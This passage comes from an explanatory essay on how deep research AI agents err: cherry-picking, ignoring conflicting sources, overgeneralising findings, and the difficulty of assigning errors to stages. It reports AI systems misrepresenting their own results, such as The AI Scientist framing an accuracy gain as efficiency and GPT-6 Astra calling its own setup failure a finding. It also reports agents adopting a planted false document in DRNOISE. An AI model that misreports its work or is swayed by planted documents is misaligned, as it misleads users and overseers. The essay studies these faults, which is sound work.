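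The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. A language model judged whether the sources supported each statement, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62). The paper's table may contain a mistake in GPT-5's scores, because it gives exactly 87.5% for three different measures and 12.5% for a fourth.

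Rasheed and colleagues describe a case of cherry-picking within one study by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but needed more resources. The system's paper still presented the outcome as "improved training efficiency", with accuracy as the main evidence. Both results came from the system's own experiment, so the unfavourable one was available when it wrote the paper.

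### When sources conflict

Sources can differ without contradicting each other. *DeepTRACE* has no measure for this distinction, but *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives usable criteria in its instructions to an AI judge. A conflict is substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different figures or dates, or reach clearly opposed conclusions. Extra detail, different wording and compatible additions don't count. The judge records a missed conflict if the agent blends conflicting sources into a single conclusion without comment.

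By these criteria, Leeds (+3) and Utrecht (+2) don't conflict, because both found higher marks and their intervals overlap from +1 to +4. Leeds does conflict with Turku (−2). A report has to mention that conflict, but it doesn't need a paragraph on the difference between Leeds and Utrecht.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 questions with a matching collection of documents, is the most direct test of how agents handle conflicting sources. One question asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, but an agent can work it out either by combining certificates with delivery records or from a second set of records on payments and gate arrivals.

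The researchers ran each question twice, the second time adding one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a false answer. For this question, the document was a short review in a trade publication that named another supplier, Orison Fabrication. All the true records were still available. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the false document.

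| Model | Correct without false document | Correct with false document | Gave the false answer to questions it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Only one document changed, so the models' general ability can't explain the fall. The agent's design made some difference, as GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in the shared set-up but 48 in MiroFlow, a separate research framework. General instructions to verify answers also reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

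An agent may give the false answer because it stopped before it found evidence against it, or because it found that evidence and didn't use it. Let r be the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. Let δ₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer without having found one, and δ₁ the chance that it does so after finding one. Then

P(false answer) = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁.

More searching can raise r but does not affect δ₁. In the search records, some agents gave the false answer after retrieving decisive evidence against it, so δ₁ matters.

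Stopping early can also do great damage by itself. Suppose an agent always answers correctly once it has a refutation, but finding one takes m steps. Before each step there is a chance s that the agent settles for the false answer. It then fails with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, that is 67%. A larger search budget wouldn't help this agent, because it stops before using up the budget it has.

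*DRNOISE* is deliberately hard. Only the false document answers the question outright, and the agents saw only short excerpts of each document. On the open web, a true answer is often stated plainly somewhere too. The models tested are also older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The results apply best to questions where someone has to piece together the truth from records while a press release or summary offers a ready answer.

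Reports on open-ended questions show fewer ignored conflicts, at least when a language model counts them. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to judge 100 runs each of two research frameworks. The judge recorded "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias" in 10 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 23 runs of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. The category also covers relying too heavily on one source, so the rate for ignored conflicts alone may be lower. The counts exclude any conflicts that the judge overlooked.

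Yu and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind can lead to others, because in Step Deep Research they often occurred together with invented content. Their counts for that system don't support this. Invented content appeared in 80 of the 100 runs, so chance alone would put it in about 18 of the 23 runs with ignored conflicts, which is the number observed. The Open Deep Research results fit the idea better, since 9 of the 10 runs with ignored conflicts also had invented content and chance would give 2 or 3. But ten runs is a small sample, and a judge that has found one serious fault in a report may be more likely to record another.

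### Wrong causes and missing premises

A research system could commit Causal Projection when reporting the results of *DRNOISE*. Agents that gave the false answer had also made shorter searches and seen fewer of the true records. A report might conclude that longer searches prevent false answers, but believing the false document could equally cause an agent to stop searching sooner. Finding out would require making agents search longer and checking whether their answers improve.

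Onweller and colleagues did vary the length of the search, and found that citations became less reliable when models could use their tools more often. They checked whether linked pages supported the claims in a report, while the other study checked final answers to questions with a single solution. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that searching longer helps. A system that merged the two studies into "longer searches make agents less accurate" would commit Cross-Study Conflation.

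Leading models also draw conclusions without the evidence to support them. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

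The failures were real, and nothing suggests that GPT-6 Astra miscounted them. But its conclusion follows only if the models had enough room to answer, which they didn't. The error is a Chain-of-Thought Leap because the conclusion depends on that unstated premise. The conclusion also names the wrong cause, but Causal Projection doesn't quite fit because its definition covers only correlations and reversed causes.

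Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Weighting evidence fairly

One objection is that every summary is selective, and good summaries treat studies unequally. Even the fair summary of the four school studies puts the lottery trials first and includes a warning about the other two. A report could reasonably use the lottery trials alone, which average −1.5, but it would then omit half the studies, as the cherry-picked report did.

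The two reports differ in what determines the weights. With yᵢ for the result of study i and wᵢ for its weight,

average = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.

In justified weighting, a study's weight wᵢ depends on how the study was done, such as its size and design. In cherry-picking, wᵢ depends on the result yᵢ, so a study counts if its result is welcome. One can test for cherry-picking by asking whether the weight would change if the result were reversed. If the Turku study had found +2 instead of −2, a report that gives lottery studies a high weight would still have given it one. A report that dismissed the study because "Finnish schools are unusual" would probably have given it more weight.

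The test has an exception when a result is so extreme that it suggests a mistake, such as a 60-point rise in marks after a change of one hour. It is then reasonable to look harder at the study because of its result, but the study should be excluded only for a fault in its method or data.

Counting every study equally is also a choice of weights. The simple average of the four results is (3 + 2 − 2 − 1) / 4 = +0.5, so the sign reverses even though no study is left out. This average gives a pupil in Leeds or Utrecht four times the weight of a pupil in Turku or Porto, because the Leeds and Utrecht studies are a quarter of the size. The table shows how the result depends on that ratio.

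| Weight of a pupil in Leeds or Utrecht, relative to one in Turku or Porto | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|
| 0 (lottery trials only) | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 1 (every pupil counts equally) | −0.7 |
| 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 (every study counts equally) | +0.5 |

The average becomes positive only if each pupil in the weaker studies gets more than 2.4 times the weight of a pupil in the stronger ones. That weighting is hard to justify, so the negative sign is fairly reliable. If the sign had changed at a ratio of 0.9, the right conclusion would have been that the sign depends on how much one trusts each design.

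A system can cherry-pick even when it cites quality as its reason for excluding studies, because nearly every study has a flaw and the system can look for flaws only in studies that contradict its conclusion. If a report rejects Porto because all the pupils came from one city, it has to reject Leeds for the same reason. Systematic reviewers guard against this by setting their criteria before they see the results. A deep research system could write its criteria into its plan before it searches, and the trajectory would then show whether it followed them.

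Some reasons for trusting a document have little to do with its evidence. In *DRNOISE*, the false summary was fluent and answered the question directly, and most of the models gave it more weight than the records. Under the benchmark's rules, a document is misleading only if its claim conflicts with the records for the same entities and period, regardless of its style, genre or apparent prestige.

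The definition of Cherry-Picked Synthesis already allows for weighting, since it covers only the omission of "stronger contradictory data". Leaving out Leeds and Utrecht is therefore not an error of this type. But the definition also excludes the omission of a contrary study of equal strength. A claim based on a report with that omission would fail the test for "supported", which requires that no equally credible source contradict the claim, yet no analysis type would quite describe the fault. The definition would be better if it covered the omission of contradictory evidence at least as strong as the evidence cited.

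A report should disclose even a justified exclusion, and one short sentence is enough. For example, "Two smaller studies of existing schools found higher marks" lets a reader who disagrees with the weighting reconsider it. The reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of deep research agents, record whether independent sources agree or disagree, or whether there is only one source. A report could label its main claims in the same way. Rasheed and colleagues propose that systems store the evidence for and against every claim as they work, and that evaluators score "contradiction transparency", or how openly a report shows conflicting evidence.

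Weighting can't settle a conflict between equally good studies. Suppose the results had been +2 in Turku and −2 in Porto, with the same design and number of pupils. The average would be zero, but "later starts make no difference" would be a poor summary, because each trial showed a clear difference. The report should give both results and say that nobody yet knows why they differ.

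## Claims that go further than the evidence

An AI system can assess its evidence fairly and still overstate what it shows. For example, it may use twelve weeks of data from four Norwegian schools to claim that "later school starts give teenagers more sleep", or say that a method "always" works because it did well in two trials. Huang and colleagues list seven types of generalisation error, each of which overstates a different property of a finding. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions and examples.

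| Type | What is stretched | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-Scope Leap (G-O1) | Population | Generalising beyond the field, task or population studied | Applying results on general web questions to biomedical ones |
| Hyperbolic Statement (G-H1) | Strength | Turning limited or conditional findings into absolutes | "Always improves performance" |
| Taxonomy Oversimplification (G-T1) | Completeness | Omitting known categories, or calling a list complete without support | "Two types of evaluation" when there is a third |
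| Conditional Collapse (G-C1) | Conditions | Dropping necessary qualifiers or assumptions | Removing "in low-resource settings" |
| Recency Extrapolation (G-R1) | Time | Projecting a recent trend into the future without evidence | A three-month rise that "will keep increasing exponentially" |
| Base-Rate Neglect (G-B1) | Magnitude | Reporting a large relative gain on a baseline near zero | A "50% gain in recall" on a base of 0.2% |
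| Single-Study Certainty (G-S1) | Certainty | Claiming a general truth from one small study | Using a lab study to support a claim about a whole industry |

One sentence can contain several types of error. The claim about teenagers goes beyond the pupils studied, drops the twelve-week limit and relies on a single small trial. Conditional Collapse and Hyperbolic Statement are especially hard to separate because both remove a limit. One workable rule is to call the error Conditional Collapse if fixing the sentence means restoring a missing phrase, and Hyperbolic Statement if it means deleting a word such as "always".

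Hyperbolic claims are easier to spot than claims that leave out a condition. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures how far claims in scientific papers overstate their evidence, found that the more overstated claims used more words such as "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing test texts that could lead a summariser to overgeneralise. In one example, the use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and a summariser might report only that "digital advisory adoption rose 12%". A reader who hasn't seen the original couldn't tell from the summary that theincrease was limited to one type of client, one region and one quarter.

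An Over-Scope Leap can also go from the general to the particular. Huang and colleagues mention reports that applied a global trend to one region without evidence from that region. The trend may not hold there, because a global average can rise while the figure for one region falls.

### A 50% gain on a base of 0.2%

With b for the base rate of recall (the share of relevant items found) and g for the relative gain,

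new rate = b × (1 + g) = 0.2% × 1.5 = 0.3%.

The improvement is 0.1 percentage points, or one more item per thousand. If recall had started at 40%, the same relative gain would have raised it to 60%, or 200 more items per thousand.

A difference between 0.2% and 0.3% could also easily be due to chance. If researchers test the old and new systems on separate sets of n items and observe these two rates, the difference reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance only when

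n ≈ 1.96² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.001² ≈ 19,000.

A small absolute change can still matter. A treatment that saves one more patient per thousand would save 10,000 more people if ten million took it. The safest practice is to give both rates and let readers judge.

Base-Rate Neglect doesn't fit well into DeepFact's scheme, because a sentence can make this error and still be true. For example, "recall rose by 50%" is true if recall went from 0.2% to 0.3%. A checker who follows the definitions would mark the sentence as supported and wouldn't choose an error type. The checker would record the error only if the sentence also made a false claim, such as that the new system finds most of the relevant items.

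### From "among the factors" to "primary factor"

Huang and colleagues altered sentences to test their checkers, including one about grit, or perseverance, in learning a second language. The sentence described a 2025 study by Botes and others of 245 users of the language app Duolingo. In the original wording, grit was "among the factors associated with better listening scores", and motivation and age also played roles. In the altered wording, grit was the "primary factor" determining the scores, "with little influence from motivation or age".

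Huang and colleagues call the planted sentence a Conditional Collapse because it removes the caveats about motivation and age. But the sentence contradicts them, which is worse than leaving them out. A pure Conditional Collapse would have said only that grit was associated with better scores. Changing "among the factors" to "primary factor" makes the claim stronger, as a Hyperbolic Statement does, and changing "associated with" to "determining" adds a causal claim.

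The original sentence may also be wrong. The study's title, visible in the web address the report cited, describes grit and age as predictors of attrition (learners giving up). The study could also have measured listening, but anyone using the original sentence as a correct reference should check.

One real error is a report's claim that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects when conditions change unpredictably. The report compared it with two older approaches: constraint programming, which looks for schedules that satisfy a set of rules, and metaheuristics, general strategies for searching many possible schedules.

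The human checker consulted reviews from 2022 to 2024, which described reinforcement learning as promising. But metaheuristics and hybrid methods were still widely regarded as the state of the art, and few studies had compared the approaches directly. The checker's verdict was "inconclusive".

Evidence about reinforcement learning alone could show that it is promising, but calling it "most promising" also requires comparing it with each of its rivals. The report's next sentence even said that reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power and has difficulty matching the best solutions of well-tuned search methods.

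Whether the claim should have received a verdict is debatable. "Most promising" looks like a value judgement, like "remarkable" in the claim about China's Olympic success, which Huang and colleagues ruled unverifiable. The checker apparently read the phrase as describing what experts in the field believe, which reviews can help to establish.

### People overstate findings too

Human fact-checkers make the same mistakes. SciFact, a dataset that pairs scientific claims with abstracts, labelled the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The evidence was a Swedish study of 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without, which found no convincing link between the disease and any common variant of the gene.

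The same abstract reported on a rare mutation, which 0.7% of the women with cancer carried and 0.4% of the others. The odds ratio was 2.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 5.15. (The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.) The interval runs from about no effect to about five times the odds, so the study couldn't rule out a large increase in risk. Other genetic research links the mutation to a higher risk. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and Huang and colleagues agreed on review. The label was wrong because it applied a finding about common variants to the whole gene.

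Overgeneralising can also make a true claim look false. In another SciFact example, the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell, was rejected because the marrow cells seemed to contribute little in a transplant experiment. That result covers one setting, and bone marrow does supply macrophages in other tissues and conditions.

Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalise automatically, often without enough evidence and without meaning to overstate. Studies of "spin", the misreporting of findings in an abstract, show how common overstatement is in general. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* examined 160 trials, but the most frequent fault was failing to mention adverse events.

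Reviews that count extrapolation separately find less of it. It made up 15% of the instances of spin counted in *Systematic reviews on tranexamic acid in shoulder arthroplasty frequently exhibit reporting bias* and 8% of those counted in *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, a study of reviews on robot-assisted knee surgery. The two studies covered only 15 and 16 abstracts, all on joint surgery, so these shares may not hold for medicine as a whole.

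### How much AI summaries broaden findings

The largest study of this problem in AI summaries is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

Two researchers classified the conclusions of each text as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one of these:

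- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding about a past sample to the present
- a recommendation for action.

Some originals also had generalised conclusions, so the measure of interest is the increase:

overgeneralisation = share of summaries with a generalised conclusion − share of originals with one.

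The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalised conclusions. The right-hand column gives the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple prompt | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
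| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Newer models generally did worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude's figure rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

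Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request may backfire in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, though they didn't test this. Length might also play a part, because a longer summary has more chances to include a generalised claim, and one such claim is enough for the whole summary to count as generalised. Asking models to work "step by step" made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

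Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The study's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain a generalised conclusion, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, that odds ratio would imply 76% for the models, which is 1.9 times the experts' rate.

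The news coverage extended the result beyond the models and summaries it covered, which is an Over-Scope Leap. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only 600 AI summaries, all of medical articles, and included no Llama model.

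The study's measure depends on grammar, so it counts trivial and serious changes alike. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain type of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT changed the wording to "does not significantly increase", which would mislead few readers. In a more serious case, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the doses, comparison and duration.

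The same measure would miss the planted sentence about Duolingo, which is in the past tense and describes a specific sample. The share of generalised summaries therefore may not match the share of misleading ones.

### Results for newer models

The models in that study are old by late-2026 standards. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but on how they rate claims rather than how they summarise. The models and 432 people saw research conclusions worded as generics ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

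Biomedical researchers' ratings of generics were 0.48 points lower than laypeople's, and psychologists' were 0.32 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. Both models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did.

The participants then chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did, even though it had given the broadest ratings. How broadly a model interprets a claim may therefore not reliably predict how it would word one.

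*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results from tests on papers about microbes and cancer. The leading models rarely invented or distorted information, and smaller models did so somewhat more often. In two instances, GPT-5 was stricter than the experts, who had unanimously judged a criterion to be met. However, the models answered set questions about the papers, which leaves less room for sweeping conclusions than a free summary does.

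Summaries that rarely contradict their sources may still overgeneralise. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarising papers at several lengths, at most 0.4% of model outputs contradicted the longer text, and more than 89% followed from it. The rest, less than 11%, did neither. An overgeneralised claim would fall in this group, because a finding about four schools neither implies nor contradicts a claim about all schools.

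Published error counts can also leave out overgeneralisation by design. Miyai and colleagues class "overly strong generalizations" as minor errors, and their headline hallucination counts cover only major ones.

### Proposed causes

Shortening a text is one obvious cause. Qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them, and in a deep research system a finding passes through several stages of shortening. Suppose a finding has m qualifiers and goes through k handovers, and each qualifier has a chance q of surviving each handover. If these chances are independent, the whole set survives with probability

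q^(m × k).

If each of four qualifiers has a 95% chance of surviving each of three handovers, the chance that all four survive to the end is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. But shortening alone can't explain why the models' claims become broader, because the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* condensed the same articles without making them significantly more general.

Models may also have learned the habit of overclaiming from scientists. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes an analysis of about 2.4 million biomedical abstracts from 1985 to 2020 that found significant growth in promotional adjectives.

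Peters and Chin-Yee put more emphasis on post-training. If the people who rate answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones, a model learns to leave out caveats. They cite earlier studies in which training on human ratings made models overconfident or less able to hedge. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than the finished models. This is weak evidence, since one model could differ from the others in many ways. They also suggest catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause, in which new training damages skills that a model already had.

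In the follow-up study, ChatGPT-5's comments often justified the bare generic as "confident" and easiest for non-experts to use, which fits the idea that post-training rewards confidence. However, a model's explanation of a choice may not reveal what caused it. As with invented references, a proper test would be to change the reward during training.

### When a wider claim is justified

A fair objection is that every useful conclusion generalises. Someone who asks whether later school starts are good for teenagers wants an answer that applies beyond the four Norwegian schools in a study. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalisation is essential to science, and they didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. If the user asked for a faithful summary, broadening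 the finding is a mistake even if the broader claim is true, but it may not be if the user asked for advice.

This objection is a good reason not to treat every generic or present-tense sentence as an error. It doesn't excuse the errors in DeepFact's scheme, because checkers assign a type only when the claim lacks support. However, the definition of "supported" requires enough evidence to "guarantee the claim as stated". No sample can guarantee a statement about people outside it, so even the best-founded generalisation would fail under a strict reading. Huang and colleagues probably intended a milder reading, since the definition also allows transparent and valid inferences.

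Whether a finding carries over to a new group depends on what influences the effect. Suppose a later start gives pupils who take the bus 30 more minutes of sleep and pupils who walk 10 more. The average gain is

share taking the bus × 30 + share walking × 10.

If 40% of the pupils in the Norwegian trial took the bus, their average gain would be 18 minutes. In a district where 90% take the bus, it would be 28 minutes, and where 10% do, it would be 12. Later starts lengthen sleep in all three places, but the 18-minute figure is correct only for the trial, so a writer can often generalise the direction of an effect without generalising its size. If the trial included no boarding pupils, there is no figure for them, and any claim about them needs other evidence.

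The size of the sample also limits what a writer can claim. Suppose the gains at the four schools had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the schools were a random sample from a group in which gains follow a normal distribution. The 95% interval for the average gain across the group is

18 ± 3.18 × 10 / √4, or about 2 to 34 minutes.

The corresponding interval for the gain at one further school is

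18 ± 3.18 × 10 × √(1 + 1/4), or about −18 to 54 minutes.

(The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only four schools.) The trial would then justify saying that later starts lengthen sleep on average at schools of this kind, but not promising a particular head teacher that pupils at their school will sleep longer.

The evidence needed to make an overgeneralised claim sound depends on the type of generalisation error. Until a writer has that evidence, a few words are usually enough to limit the claim to what the existing evidence supports.

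| Type | Evidence that would justify the wider claim | Wording to use without it |
|---|---|---|
| G-O1 | Similar results in the other group, or good reason to think the groups respond alike | "At four Norwegian secondary schools" |
| G-H1 | A thorough search that found no exceptions, or comparisons with every rival | "In most of the trials" |
| G-T1 | A reliable source that sets out to list every category | "Two common types" |
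| G-C1 | Results from cases where the condition doesn't hold | "On school nights" |
| G-R1 | A longer series, and a cause that is likely to persist | "Over the past three months" |
| G-B1 | A gain that is also large in absolute terms | "From 0.2% to 0.3%" |
| G-S1 | Independent studies with similar results | "One small trial found" |

### How to mark an inference

In the 2026 follow-up, 64% of participants preferred "this study suggests" for reporting a single result, and 16% preferred the past tense. Many disliked "might", and one wrote that a conclusion worded that way "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

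Cautious wording seems to reduce a writer's credibility little, if at all. Peters and colleagues found that, across all participants, past-tense conclusions scored 0.05 points higher for credibility than generics on a five-point scale. Hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower than generics, but they included conclusions with the unpopular "might".

The right amount of hedging also depends on the subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all abstracts in most fields, but less consistently in two journals, one on fractals and one on electronics. This may be because a mathematical proof leaves less uncertainty to express.

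*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared the wording and accuracy of six models on 2,500 scientific concepts and found no correlation between confident language and factual accuracy. A reader therefore can't tell from the hedges or confident wording in an AI report which claims are well supported.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make models summarise results in the past tense by adding an instruction to users' prompts. This would prevent some overgeneralisation, but it would also remove justified conclusions that the user needs. A better approach is to state the finding and the inference separately:

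"In a trial at four Norwegian secondary schools, pupils slept 18 minutes longer on school nights after the schools moved their start time from eight o'clock to nine. This suggests that similar schools would see some gain on average, but the trial lasted only twelve weeks and included no boarding pupils."

A reader who doubts the inference can still use the finding, and a checker can give each sentence its own verdict.

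## Whether an error can be assigned to one stage

One reason to sort errors by stage is to find out how to improve a system. If most errors arise in collection, its developer should work on the search. If most arise in generalisation, the developer should change how the system words its conclusions. This reasoning depends on three premises:

1. Every error belongs to one stage.
2. A checker can tell from the report which stage that is.
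3. Knowing the stage shows what to repair.

A developer who wants to act on error counts needs all three of these premises to hold, but Huang and colleagues did not need any of them because they used their error types mainly to insert realistic errors into sentences.

### Errors that fit more than one stage

Huang and colleagues illustrate both Omitted Counter-Evidence (collection) and Cherry-Picked Synthesis (analysis) with a report that leaves out a meta-analysis. Which type applies depends on whether the system had found the meta-analysis. That question doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer, because a system can lose a study at several points.

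| How the report came to ignore the meta-analysis | Type | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The plan included no search for contrary evidence | C-CP | Add such a search to every plan |
| The system searched, but the search engine didn't return it | C-CP | Use better queries or another database |
| It appeared in a list of results, but the system didn't open it | Unclear | Change how the system chooses what to open |
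| The system opened it, but a summary left out the finding | Unclear | Keep the original passages |
| The finding reached the notes but not the report | A-B1 | Change the instructions for writing |

The report could contain the same sentence in all five cases. If the system has several agents, the error type can also depend on which agent one looks at. A searching agent may have read the meta-analysis while the orchestrator, which wrote the report, never received it.

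Omissions occur even when collection can't be the cause. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a test of survey writing, gave models the source material they needed, but low-scoring models still left out many of the required points. These models added more unsupported statements when the task also set rules for organising the survey.

A gap in the evidence can also cause an error in the writing. Yu and colleagues define "synthesis hallucination" as weakly grounded content that an agent generates when its evidence is incomplete or insufficient. They name the error after synthesis but define it as the result of a failure in collection.

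Wrong citations can also be hard to assign to one stage. Huang and colleagues count the swap of the Guo and Forsberg citations in the sentence about resistance genes as a collection error. A real system could make the same swap after collecting its sources correctly, by mixing up two entries in its notes as it writes. Huang and colleagues made the planted swap by editing a finished sentence, so it involved no collection.

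Some sentences contain errors from two stages. The sentence about language learners' emotions gave a correlation for the wrong thing, which is an analysis error, and widened emotional engagement to engagement in general, which is a generalisation error. DeepFact's checkers chose one error category for each unsupported claim. A sentence can take the verdict of its worst part only because verdicts are ranked. Swapped terms and overgeneralisations have no such ranking, so the same rule can't choose between them.

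When a sentence contains errors from two stages, the choice of which one to record can change which stage appears to produce the most errors. Suppose that, of 100 wrong sentences, 20 contain only a collection error, 30 only an analysis error, 20 only a generalisation error, and 30 both an analysis and a generalisation error. If checkers always record the analysis error in the mixed sentences, analysis accounts for 60% of recorded errors and generalisation for 20%. If they always record the generalisation error, the shares are 30% and 50%. Recording every error in a sentence would avoid this problem.

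### The kind of fault and the step where it arose

A checker can remove much of this overlap by recording what is wrong with a claim separately from where in the process it went wrong. In the swap of Guo and Forsberg, the fault is a wrong attribution, and it arose in the wording of the sentence. "Collection error" is a reasonable name for that kind of fault, but it misleadingly suggests that the fault arose during collection.

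In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 465 questions with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks, which gave 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into steps with a single goal, such as finding a document or comparing two candidates. They gave each step one of eight labels for the agent's activity, from planning to writing the final answer, and gave each faulty step one of 18 further labels for its main fault.

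The two sets of labels were related but not interchangeable. Errors in choosing which candidate answers to consider were concentrated in retrieval, and errors about the conditions in the question were more common when the agent was making a decision. Failures of evidence clustered around both checking sources and writing the final answer, so knowing that a claim lacks evidence doesn't show which step to change.

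Retrieval steps were frequent but relatively unlikely to be faulty, while decisions and final answers had much higher error rates. This doesn't prove that most mistakes originate late, because Wang and colleagues also mark a step as faulty if it relies on or repeats an earlier mistake. One bad retrieval can therefore make both a decision and the final answer count as faulty.

An error in the process may not make the answer wrong. Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one faulty step. Counts based on finished reports miss these faults. The questions had short answers, so the share could be different for long reports.

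Other schemes include a stage that DeepFact lacks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. Given the agent's full trajectory and the original paper, a language model assigned each wrong or missing claim to planning, implementation, running the experiment or forming the conclusion. Most errors were in planning or forming the conclusion.

In DeepFact's scheme, a planning error shows up only through its effects. Suppose a user asks about teenagers but the plan says "pupils", and the system collects studies of primary schools. A checker would probably record a Contextual Mismatch or an Over-Scope Leap, depending on how the report worded its conclusion. Neither label would show a developer that the error began in the plan. *FIRE-Bench*'s categories are mutually exclusive only within each stage, so a claim could fit one category under planning and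 another under conclusions.

Each error belongs to one stage only by convention. A rule such as "wrong attributions count as collection errors" can assign every error to a single stage, but a wrong attribution may still have arisen after the system gathered its evidence.

### What the trajectory can add

A reader can see from the source that a report turned 18 minutes into 18 per cent, but needs the trajectory to tell whether the system had retrieved a study that the report leaves out.

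Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the trajectories of deep research systems. They treat a trajectory as a repeated cycle of planning, searching and summarising, with the final report as the last summary. Their scheme has four categories.

| | Something wrong is present | Something needed is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Actions that depart from the request, repeat earlier work or build on a fabricated claim | Conditions in the user's request that no action addressed |
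| Summarising | Fabricated or misattributed claims | Relevant retrieved material that the system didn't use |

The scheme leaves out searching because external search engines do it. It can therefore show that a system ignored a study it had retrieved, but not that the system failed to find one.

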